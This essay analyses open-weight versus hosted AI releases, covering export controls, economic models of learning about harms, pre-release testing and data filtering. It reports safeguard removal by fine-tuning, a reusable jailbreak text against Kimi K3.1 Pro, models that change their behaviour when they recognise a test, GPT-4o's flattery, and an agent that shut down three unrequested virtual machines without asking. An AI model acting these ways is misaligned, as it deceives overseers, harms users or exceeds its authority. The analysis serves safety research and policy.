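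The exemption makes sense for weights that are already public, because a ban would burden law-abiding companies without removing any copies. But it would have given developers an odd incentive to publish private weights. A company would have needed a licence to send them to a foreign customer, but apparently not to post them for the whole world, even though nobody could reverse a public release.

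In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to control access to hosted models instead. It told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards.

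*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government could also have lifted the restriction because it was satisfied with the new safeguards. The order's legal basis was doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that the order targeted the models themselves rather than particular outputs, and that the department had earlier said that potential access alone did not count as releasing technology. Anthropic could comply with the order, and the government could then lift it, only because Anthropic still had the weights.

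China proposed different limits in a draft it published on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list. It would prohibit the export of some, including AI systems that generate malicious code, and require permission for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

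Under the draft, a Chinese company would be exporting a restricted model if it installed the model on a customer's computers abroad, but not if it let foreigners use it through a website or an API. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to the commerce ministry, the distinction depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to control irreversible transfers, though distillation weakens it.

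The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministry says this is meant to create good conditions for international exchange, which would help Chinese developers who want foreigners to build on their models. The exemption is also practical, because neither Beijing nor Washington can recall a file once it has been published.

Under Beijing's draft AI export rules, new open-source releases of controlled technology would get simplified licences, approved almost as soon as the developer reports the release. The government would therefore know about a release but have little time to examine it. This is the draft's weakest part for preventing irreversible harm. Consultation closed on 15 November, and companies must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on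 AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Governments have more lasting control over chips. A developer needs huge numbers of them to train a leading model, and they are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell. AsiaOne reports that US chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that they can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead.

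A delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Chip controls slow the training of future models, which in Commey's terms lowers the rate at which adversaries get substitutes. They can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already trained, and they do little to stop someone who needs only a few chips to run a small model.

Some controls could even shift the balance toward attackers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* says some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. A ban on using such models would have stopped defenders like Hugging Face's security team from using GLM-5.2, at least in the United States, while criminals would have ignored the ban.

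### What to measure before a release

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured well. Estimates of them for a particular model would show whether withholding it is likely to do more good than harm:

| What to measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How long skilled adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route | If they need only weeks, withholding does little against them |
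| How long defenders need to get a substitute they can legally use, and what it costs them | The longer they wait, the more protection withholding sacrifices |
| How long defenders take to turn access into working protection | This determines how long a defender-first window must be |
| How many people could misuse the model only if it were public, and how much harm they would do | This can justify withholding even when skilled adversaries already have a substitute |
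| How much extra protection wider access produces, and whether attack or defence is cheaper | Publishing helps defence only if defenders use the weights |
| How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, and how long an exception takes | Frequent refusals mean that defenders don't really have access |

Some of these are fairly easy to estimate for hacking. Before a release, testers could run the best available open models on the same tasks as the new one to see whether a substitute already exists. Developers could give a sample of companies early access and record how long they take to install fixes. A provider could count how often its model refuses requests from verified security teams.

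The number of new misusers is much harder to estimate, because they have not yet done anything. Earlier releases could provide some evidence. If publishing a model's weights enabled many more attackers, we would expect a rise in the kinds of attack the model is good at, compared with similar attacks where it offers little help. A rise in both would point to some other cause. This method would be unacceptable for a weapon that could kill millions of people, because it relies on waiting for attacks to happen.

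The answers will also change. Commey recommends reviewing a decision when a new foreign model appears, running a model becomes much cheaper, someone removes a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. A developer that has withheld its weights can then publish them or wait longer, but one that has already published can apply what the review finds only to its next model.

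## Are harms discovered by waiting or by use?

Withholding a model's weights lets a developer decide later whether to release them, but the delay helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Researchers may discover some dangers in a laboratory, whether or not the public has the model. Other dangers may appear only when many people use it, so a developer that waits would learn nothing about them. Economists have modelled both situations and reached very different recommendations.

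### If time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and from then on it does damage every year in any industry still using it. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming, and how fast they learn doesn't depend on how many industries have switched.

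When a disaster happens, some industries can return to the old technology at once and suffer no damage, but others can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

Suppose an industry would produce *O* a year with the old technology and *N* with the new one, and that a disaster would do damage *D* a year, at least as much as *N*. It should switch if

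*N* − *O* > *p* × λ × η × [*O* / (ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − *N*) / (ρ − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching. On the right, *p* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the industry would be stuck. The brackets contain a stuck industry's loss, which is the old technology's output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing each yearly amount by the discount rate ρ minus its growth rate *g* gives the value today of all the later years.

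Because η multiplies the whole loss, the reason for caution disappears when η is zero. The industry should then switch as soon as the new technology produces more, however likely or severe the disaster. This conclusion is too strong for real life, where people usually suffer some damage before they find the cause and stop. But it explains why an argument for delay that is convincing for published weights may be weak for a hosted model.

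An example shows how much η matters. An industry produces 100 a year with the old technology and could produce 120 with the new one, but a disaster would do 360 of damage a year. The other values, from Acemoglu and Lensman, are a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, a 5% yearly arrival rate, a 4% discount rate and 2% growth for the old technology, so the chance of a disaster this year is 1%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, a stuck industry loses 100/0.02 + 240/0.014, or about 22,100.

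| Chance of being stuck | Expected loss if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Expected loss if it grows 3.8% a year | Is an extra 20 a year worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 5% | 11.1 | 62.5 | Only with slower growth |
| 50% | 110.7 | 625 | No |

In the middle row, faster growth makes an otherwise good switch harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. A more capable technology does more damage when misused, so the damage also grows faster. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, starting a few years late loses only a small part of them. In their illustration, where half the industries would be stuck, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption with 2.6% growth and almost 60 years with 3.8%.

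These figures are not forecasts. Total damage is seven times as large with 3.8% growth as with 2.6%, because 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate. The calculation also assumes that the damage keeps growing forever and nobody learns to limit it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse, and they find that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner when the damage from a disaster would be smaller than what the technology produces. Their result therefore applies only to technologies that would do more harm than good after a disaster.

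### If only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025) objects in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that a pause may teach people very little. Researchers can't easily find out in a laboratory whether a chatbot will discourage students, because that depends on how students, teachers and examiners respond to it. If only real use reveals such harms, waiting delays both the benefits and the discovery of the harms.

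Gans's model has two periods. In each, full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1. If the technology is harmful, full use also causes a harm of 3, for a net loss of 2. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. At the start, people put the probability that the technology is harmful at *p*. If it is harmful, their chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of full use they choose, so half use reveals the harm half the time.

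Suppose first that people can stop using the technology. With full use, they gain 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if it is safe, and lose 2 and then stop if it is harmful. The expected value is

1.9(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 1.9 − 3.9*p*

This is positive if *p* is below about 49%. If people could learn nothing from use, they should adopt the technology only if *p* were below 33%. When *p* is between 33% and about 49%, the first period does more harm than good on average, but what people learn from it outweighs the loss.

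Now suppose that people can expand their use in the second period but can't reduce it. If they choose a share *x* in the first period, the expected value is

(1 − 3*p*)(*x* + 0.9) + 1.8*px*(1 − *x*)

The first part is what they would get if they used *x* now and everything later, regardless of what they found out. The second part is the gain from finding out in time. With probability *px*, they discover the harm and avoid expanding into the remaining 1 − *x*, which would have lost them 2 per unit. Using more of the technology makes a discovery more likely but leaves less harm to avoid, until at full use people learn everything but can't act on any of it.

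The best share is (1 − 1.2*p*) / 3.6*p*, capped at full use. Full use is best only when *p* is at most about 21%. Above that, the best share falls as *p* rises, and once *p* passes about 37.5%, even the best share has a negative expected value, so people should not use the technology at all.

| Chance of harm | Best use if people can stop | Expected value | Best use if they can't | Expected value |
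|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | 1.12 | Full | 0.76 |
| 30% | Full | 0.73 | 59% | 0.28 |
| 45% | Full | 0.15 | None | 0 |
| 50% | None | 0 | None | 0 |

All these figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft. The thresholds printed there differ because of two errors. A minus sign that should be a plus would put the reversible limit at 90%. The upper irreversible limit, which comes to 42%, leaves out the comparison with not using the technology at all.

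Irreversibility is not always a reason to use a technology less. If the chance of harm is 35%, people who can't learn anything more about the technology should not use it. If they can learn by using it, the best share of use is 46%, even though they can't reverse it. Gans concludes that the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious about an irreversible technology but can make pessimists more willing to use it.

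### Hosting first

Publishing weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, because a developer can't publish part of a model or stop the first people who download it from passing it on. In Gans's example, with a 30% chance of harm, publishing to everyone immediately is worth 0.19, while waiting one period, learning nothing and then publishing is worth 0.09. So Gans is right that a pause without learning is a poor policy, even for weights.

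A test changes this quickly. Suppose testers use the waiting period to examine the model, never reject a safe one and catch a dangerous one with probability *t*. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × [0.7 − 0.6(1 − *t*)] = 0.09 + 0.54*t*

Waiting for the test is worth more than 0.19 if the test catches more than about 19% of dangerous models, so even a mediocre test would justify waiting before publishing weights. For a hosted model, even a perfect test would not justify waiting, because waiting would be worth 0.63, while letting people use the model immediately is worth 0.73. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, similarly suggests looking for more reliable laboratory tests when adoption is irreversible.

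A developer that intends to publish weights can also host the model first and learn from its use. If the trial revealed any danger, the developer could end it and keep the weights private; otherwise, it could publish them in the second period. Hosting first is worth 0.73, the same as a reversible technology and nearly four times as much as publishing immediately. But the trial has to last long enough for problems to appear. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after only eleven days of hosting.

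A hosted trial with safeguards on may also miss the worst misuse, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Closing a trial does not undo the harm already done, so nobody should use a public trial to find out whether a model can help start a pandemic. If the harm in Gans's example were 30 instead of 3, full use of even a reversible technology would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 6%. If the harm were 300, the limit would be 0.6%.

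### Starting with a few users

A small trial does less harm than a large one, so it matters how much the first few users can teach. In Gans's model, 1% of full use gives a 1% chance of discovering a harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic. If *K* users would be enough to produce information for certain, they assume that a trial with *m* users produces it with probability

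(*m* / *K*)^*a*

where *a* is less than 1. If *a* is 0.5, a trial with 1% of the necessary users has a 10% chance of success, and one with 25% has a 50% chance. The smaller *a* is, the more a tiny trial can teach.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator either allow a release immediately or first require a limited trial and use its results to decide whether the developer may release the model widely or must withdraw it. They prefer this to charging developers for harm afterwards, because developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society will underestimate what they will owe. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company running such a trial.

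Sam Altman said in a 2025 interview that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks was to "ship product and learn". Yet the same year he postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests. The two positions are consistent if he meant hosted products, which OpenAI can change after release.

Small trials should be good at finding common faults but poor at finding the rare user who wants to do harm. If one user in 100,000 would discover a serious way to misuse a model, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including such a person, while ten million users would include about a hundred. Companies also tend to choose people they trust for restricted trials, which makes the trials safer but less likely to reveal misuse.

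In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people as learning both as time passes and as a technology is used. They assume that the technology's scale cannot be reduced once it has grown, and that the company in charge cares too little about harm to others. A regulator could cap how far the company may expand in each period, setting each new cap according to what people have learned so far. They prove that, under these assumptions, this policy gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

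The provider of a hosted model could apply this kind of cap by admitting a thousand users, then a million. There is no obvious way to cap the number of users of an open-weight model after its weights are published. A regulator could instead limit how much more capable each new open-weight model is than the last, which would give people time to learn from the weaker ones. Each release would still be irreversible, but it would be a smaller step.

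### How people found recent dangers

Both waiting and use revealed dangers of AI in 2025 and 2026. Developers caught some problems before release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, but a developer needs to settle such doubts before publishing weights. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests.

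Other problems appeared in use. OpenAI let its own staff use a model designed for long tasks, then paused that use after incidents occurred. It could do this because it controlled every copy of the model. It then built new tests from the failures and found that models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in real use.

Testers also have to look for the right danger. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recalls that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. An AI laboratory that carefully tests whether its model will help with weapons could similarly fail to notice that the model deletes users' work.

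OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. It takes recent conversations with an older model, replaces that model's answers with the new model's, and searches the results for new kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) evaluates this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across those releases, and it appeared with GPT-5.1. They found that an automated check of the simulated conversations would have caught it before release.

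This is encouraging, but it is one success, and the researchers analysed GPT-5.1 after its release. They made predictions without knowing the outcome only for GPT-5.4. The method also has trouble imitating the tools a model uses, such as a file system or a web browser. That is a serious gap for AI agents, which can do irreversible damage with such tools. Still, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a relevant case that a simulation detected. A user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them.

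Realistic tests are also harder for models to recognise. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A laboratory could then wait for years and learn only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that simulated deployment brought models' awareness of being tested much closer to its level in real conversations than traditional tests did.

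These tests combine the two kinds of learning, because the conversations come from people who used earlier models. A developer that publishes weights gets no such records from people who run the model on their own computers, so it also loses some of its ability to discover dangers. Outside researchers who study the weights can partly make up for this, but they can't see what other people do with their copies either.

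We can't tell what share of dangers testing finds, because most of these cases come from companies that chose to publish them. An outside evaluator with access to a company's records could count the serious problems that appeared after each release and check how many the earlier tests had missed. If tests were improving, the share they missed should fall, even as the models became more capable.

Even good tests of a hosted model would not show what people do after removing its safeguards. Before publishing weights, a developer could therefore host the model, collect the most worrying requests, and run them on a private copy without safeguards. The results would be a better guide to what downloaders could do than the hosted trial alone, and the developer would have them while it could still withhold the weights.

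## What can be corrected once weights or content are public?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it published that August. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compared the two cases, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. Some correction is still possible after an open-weight release, but most of it depends on what the developer did beforehand.

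### Refusals and missing knowledge

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that check questions and answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the filters and remove the refusals, usually quickly and cheaply. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that Hugging Face had about 7,000 models that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards. The best methods for making trained refusals harder to remove withstood a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights, so removing the refusals takes very little time.

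Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. A developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place by leaving it out of the training data. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes data, computing power and skill.

Filtering doesn't make misuse impossible. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most make undoing it a lot of work. Filtering is also preventive. A developer that discovers a danger after release can filter the data for its next model, but that won't change the copies people already have.

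### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the researchers removed documents about biology that someone could misuse.

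The filters flagged any document that contained at least two entries from a list of technical terms. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder one also dropped all flagged documents for most of the training, but in the final stage it passed them to a small classifier and kept those the classifier judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

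The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Someone who always chose the longest answer would get 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version, in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

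The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled the added safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about dangerous biology. Filtering therefore helps with cases where well-meaning users can otherwise disable a model's safeguards by accident.

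However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes such material, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little if an attacker could have found the passage with a search engine. That is reasonable for a simple fact, but a capable model might also explain the passage and help when an experiment fails.

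The attack also took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and a government or a well-funded group could use far more computing power. The models tested were small. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many, and nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filtering because they learn more from each document. The experiments are good evidence that filtering lasts longer than refusals, but they don't show that it would keep the filtered knowledge out of a leading model for years.

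### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also find out before release what an attacker could turn its model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals without making it less capable, then trained one version to be better at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be better at hacking.

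Testing only the version OpenAI planned to release would have measured a safeguard that any serious attacker would remove. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat human experts, who scored about 20%.

OpenAI compared the altered versions with o3, a hosted model it had judged below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

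| Area | Compared with o3 | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
| Biology, tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival, with a web browser |
| Hacking puzzles, professional level | Worse | Would need about 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them |
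| Five simulated computer networks | Both failed every one unless given hints | Often managed time and tools badly |

OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also left the rival open-weight models unaltered, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

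Such a test also goes out of date, because someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can alter the model with the methods and data available in 2028. The developer therefore has to leave a safety margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

OpenAI had also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data by filtering for hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. But gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This result may not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset does not remove a subject from it. A fact that appeared in a hundred documents would still appear in about fifty. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering seem to matter, but developers rarely publish enough of them for anyone to compare.

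### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot gave an unusually clear account of filtering when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had noticed its models getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws with further training, although it had not set out to teach them hacking. It traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

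It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run commands of the model's choosing. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
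|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

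One likely reason is that Moonshot began filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, were never trained on the filtered documents. Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology. A programmer has to understand a flaw to fix it, so a model good at repairing software will contain much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

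Moonshot justified the release by saying it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said K3.1 Pro remained behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

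The rule is better than having none, and Moonshot published numbers to support it. But the comparison with hosted models misses part of the risk. Their providers can watch for attacks and cut off the attackers, so a slightly weaker open model could still be more useful to a criminal. The comparison with DeepSeek's model is more relevant to marginal risk. Filtering mattered more there than the size of its effect suggests, because without it K3.1 Pro would have scored about five points above DeepSeek's model instead of about five points below. The rule also sets no fixed limit, so whenever hosted models improve, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous model a few months later.

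Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. On 9 November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported tests by the research organisation FAR.AI. When the testers asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they used a short piece of text that could be reused for every request, it gave harmful help up to 99.4% of the time. Its refusals therefore offer almost no protection against anyone who knows such a text, even if they don't fine-tune the model.

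This finding concerns the model's willingness to help, not how much hacking ability it lost when the data was removed. Outsiders would struggle to measure that loss because they have the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, and reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

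### What a developer can still do after release

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the available safeguards. The institute's researchers rank filtering the training data, which reduces the danger, and full-access audits among the most important. In these audits, testers get the weights and measure the danger by trying to make the model as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. These rankings are the researchers' best guesses and could change.

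| Measure | When it applies | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Before release | Leaves the model with little dangerous knowledge | Filters make mistakes, and users can supply what is missing |
| Full-access audit | Before release | Estimates the worst an attacker could do | Helps only if the developer acts on the result |
| Training the model to resist tampering | Before release | Suppresses harmful abilities | People can undo current methods in minutes |
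| Filters supplied with the model | During use | Prevent accidents and hinder unskilled misusers | Anyone can switch them off |
| Watermarks and other tracing | After release | Help identify which model someone used | People can remove them with some effort |
| Ending downloads or offering a safer replacement | After release | Slows the spread and makes the old model less popular | Existing copies still work |

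Both of the institute's top choices are measures taken before release. Those available after release work mainly on people who mean no harm. An ordinary company will probably switch to a safer version if it works as well, but a fraudster has no reason to. Tracing may be more useful for liability than for safety, since a victim who can show which model a criminal used has a better chance of suing its developer.

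Casper describes a split release, in which a developer keeps more control by publishing only some layers of a model and running the rest on its own servers. Users could study and adapt the published layers, but the whole model would stop working if the developer switched off its servers. This would make the release partly reversible, although researchers still have to make the approach secure and efficient. Users would also lose the independence that leads many people to want open weights.

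Once a model is fully published, its developer can slow new downloads and win over cooperative users, but can do almost nothing about a determined person who already has a copy.

### Removing images

Photographs and videos are easier to correct than weights, because most people see them on a few large platforms that can delete them. The usual method is notice and takedown, in which someone reports an item and the platform removes it. However, each copy has to be removed separately, and people may save new ones in the meantime.

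Fast removal matters a great deal. Suppose one person sees a fake intimate image when it first appears, and the total number of viewers doubles every six hours. If the platform removes the image after 24 hours, 16 people will have seen it. After 48 hours, 256 will have.

How fast platforms remove content seems to depend heavily on the consequences they face for leaving it up. Qiwei and colleagues tested this on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). They made 50 nude images of people who did not exist, posted them, and reported half as copyright violations and half as intimate images shared without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

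The images were alike, so the difference came from the kind of report. US copyright law can make a platform liable if it ignores a valid notice, and in 2024 no federal law did the same for intimate images. The study was small and covered only one platform, but a gap of 25 removals to none is very unlikely to be chance. Most victims of deepfakes could not have used a copyright notice, because they don't own the copyright in a picture that somebody else generated.

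Compliance with voluntary promises can also decline over time. The European Commission regularly checked how large platforms handled reports of illegal hate speech under a voluntary code. In 2020 the platforms reviewed about 90% of the reports within 24 hours and removed 71% of the reported content. By 2022 both figures had fallen to 64%. Hate speech is harder to judge than an intimate image, so these removal rates are not directly comparable with those on X.

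Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against platforms that don't comply, which gives them a stronger reason to remove the images. The 48 hours start with the request, so a victim who finds an image after a month gets no help for that month. The short deadline may also lead platforms to remove lawful images.

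James Strahler's prison sentence came under the Act's criminal rules, so it isn't evidence of how quickly platforms respond. Repeating the experiment on X would be the best way to find out. If the Act works, nearly all reports of intimate images should now lead to removal within two days, and the gap between them and copyright reports should almost disappear.

Platforms can use digital fingerprints to find copies without waiting for a new report. A simple version shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, producing a string of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture or changing its colours slightly leaves most of the string the same, so a platform can treat two pictures as copies when their strings differ in only a few places. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

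Victims can use this method before an image spreads. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, creates the fingerprint on the victim's device, so the victim doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. Participating platforms receive the fingerprint and can then block uploads that match it.

Matching works only for known images on platforms that take part. It is less useful against AI-generated images because someone with an image generator can make a new fake with a new fingerprint in seconds. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Nobody can delete these models once they are public, even though platforms can delete the images.

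Correction can therefore end most of the public circulation of a particular image, if the victim finds it early and the platforms cooperate.

### Deletion orders and unlearning

Information is harder to correct than images because it can survive in a different form. A company might delete someone's medical records but keep a model trained on them.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete the model too. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The agency said the company had misled users about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. This is a strong remedy because it takes away what the company gained from the data.

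A deletion order works only on what the company still controls. If Everalbum had published its model's weights, it could have deleted its own copy while thousands of others stayed in use.

Deleting a whole model because of a few records can also be wasteful. The cleanest alternative is to retrain it without those records, which costs about as much as the original training. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data.

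Unlearning has not been reliable so far. O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover the supposedly forgotten knowledge, that unlearning can damage a model's other abilities, and that it is hard to tell whether it has worked. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, one of the added safeguards that failed under harmless fine-tuning was an unlearning method that had suppressed the dangerous knowledge without removing it.

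This weakness matters less for a hosted model, because users can't alter the weights and the provider can add filters. Unlearning may be enough to stop a hosted chatbot from repeating somebody's address. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to do the unlearning before release, and an attacker could then try to reverse it.

No order or technique can remove knowledge from people who already have it, so a deletion order can only make the information harder for others to find. That may still help if most would-be attackers are lazy or unskilled.

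### Defences that recall nothing

Society can reduce the harm from published weights or information without getting them back. If a public model can find a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and 900 of them install a fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against those 900. The model is still public, but it is less dangerous. The other 100 hospitals may face more attacks, though, because criminals will look for those without the fix.

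Defences like this work whichever model the attacker used, so nobody has to find a defendant. A bank that holds unusual transfers for a day could stop a fraudster from taking a pensioner's money, even if it doesn't know the fraudster used AI.

Biological weapons need physical materials, so defenders can also try to control access to those materials. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software often missed them. They worked with the software's makers on an update, which greatly improved detection but did not catch everything. The update didn't require anyone to withdraw the AI tools, many of which were already public. But it protects only against orders placed with companies that use it, and some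 companies don't screen at all.

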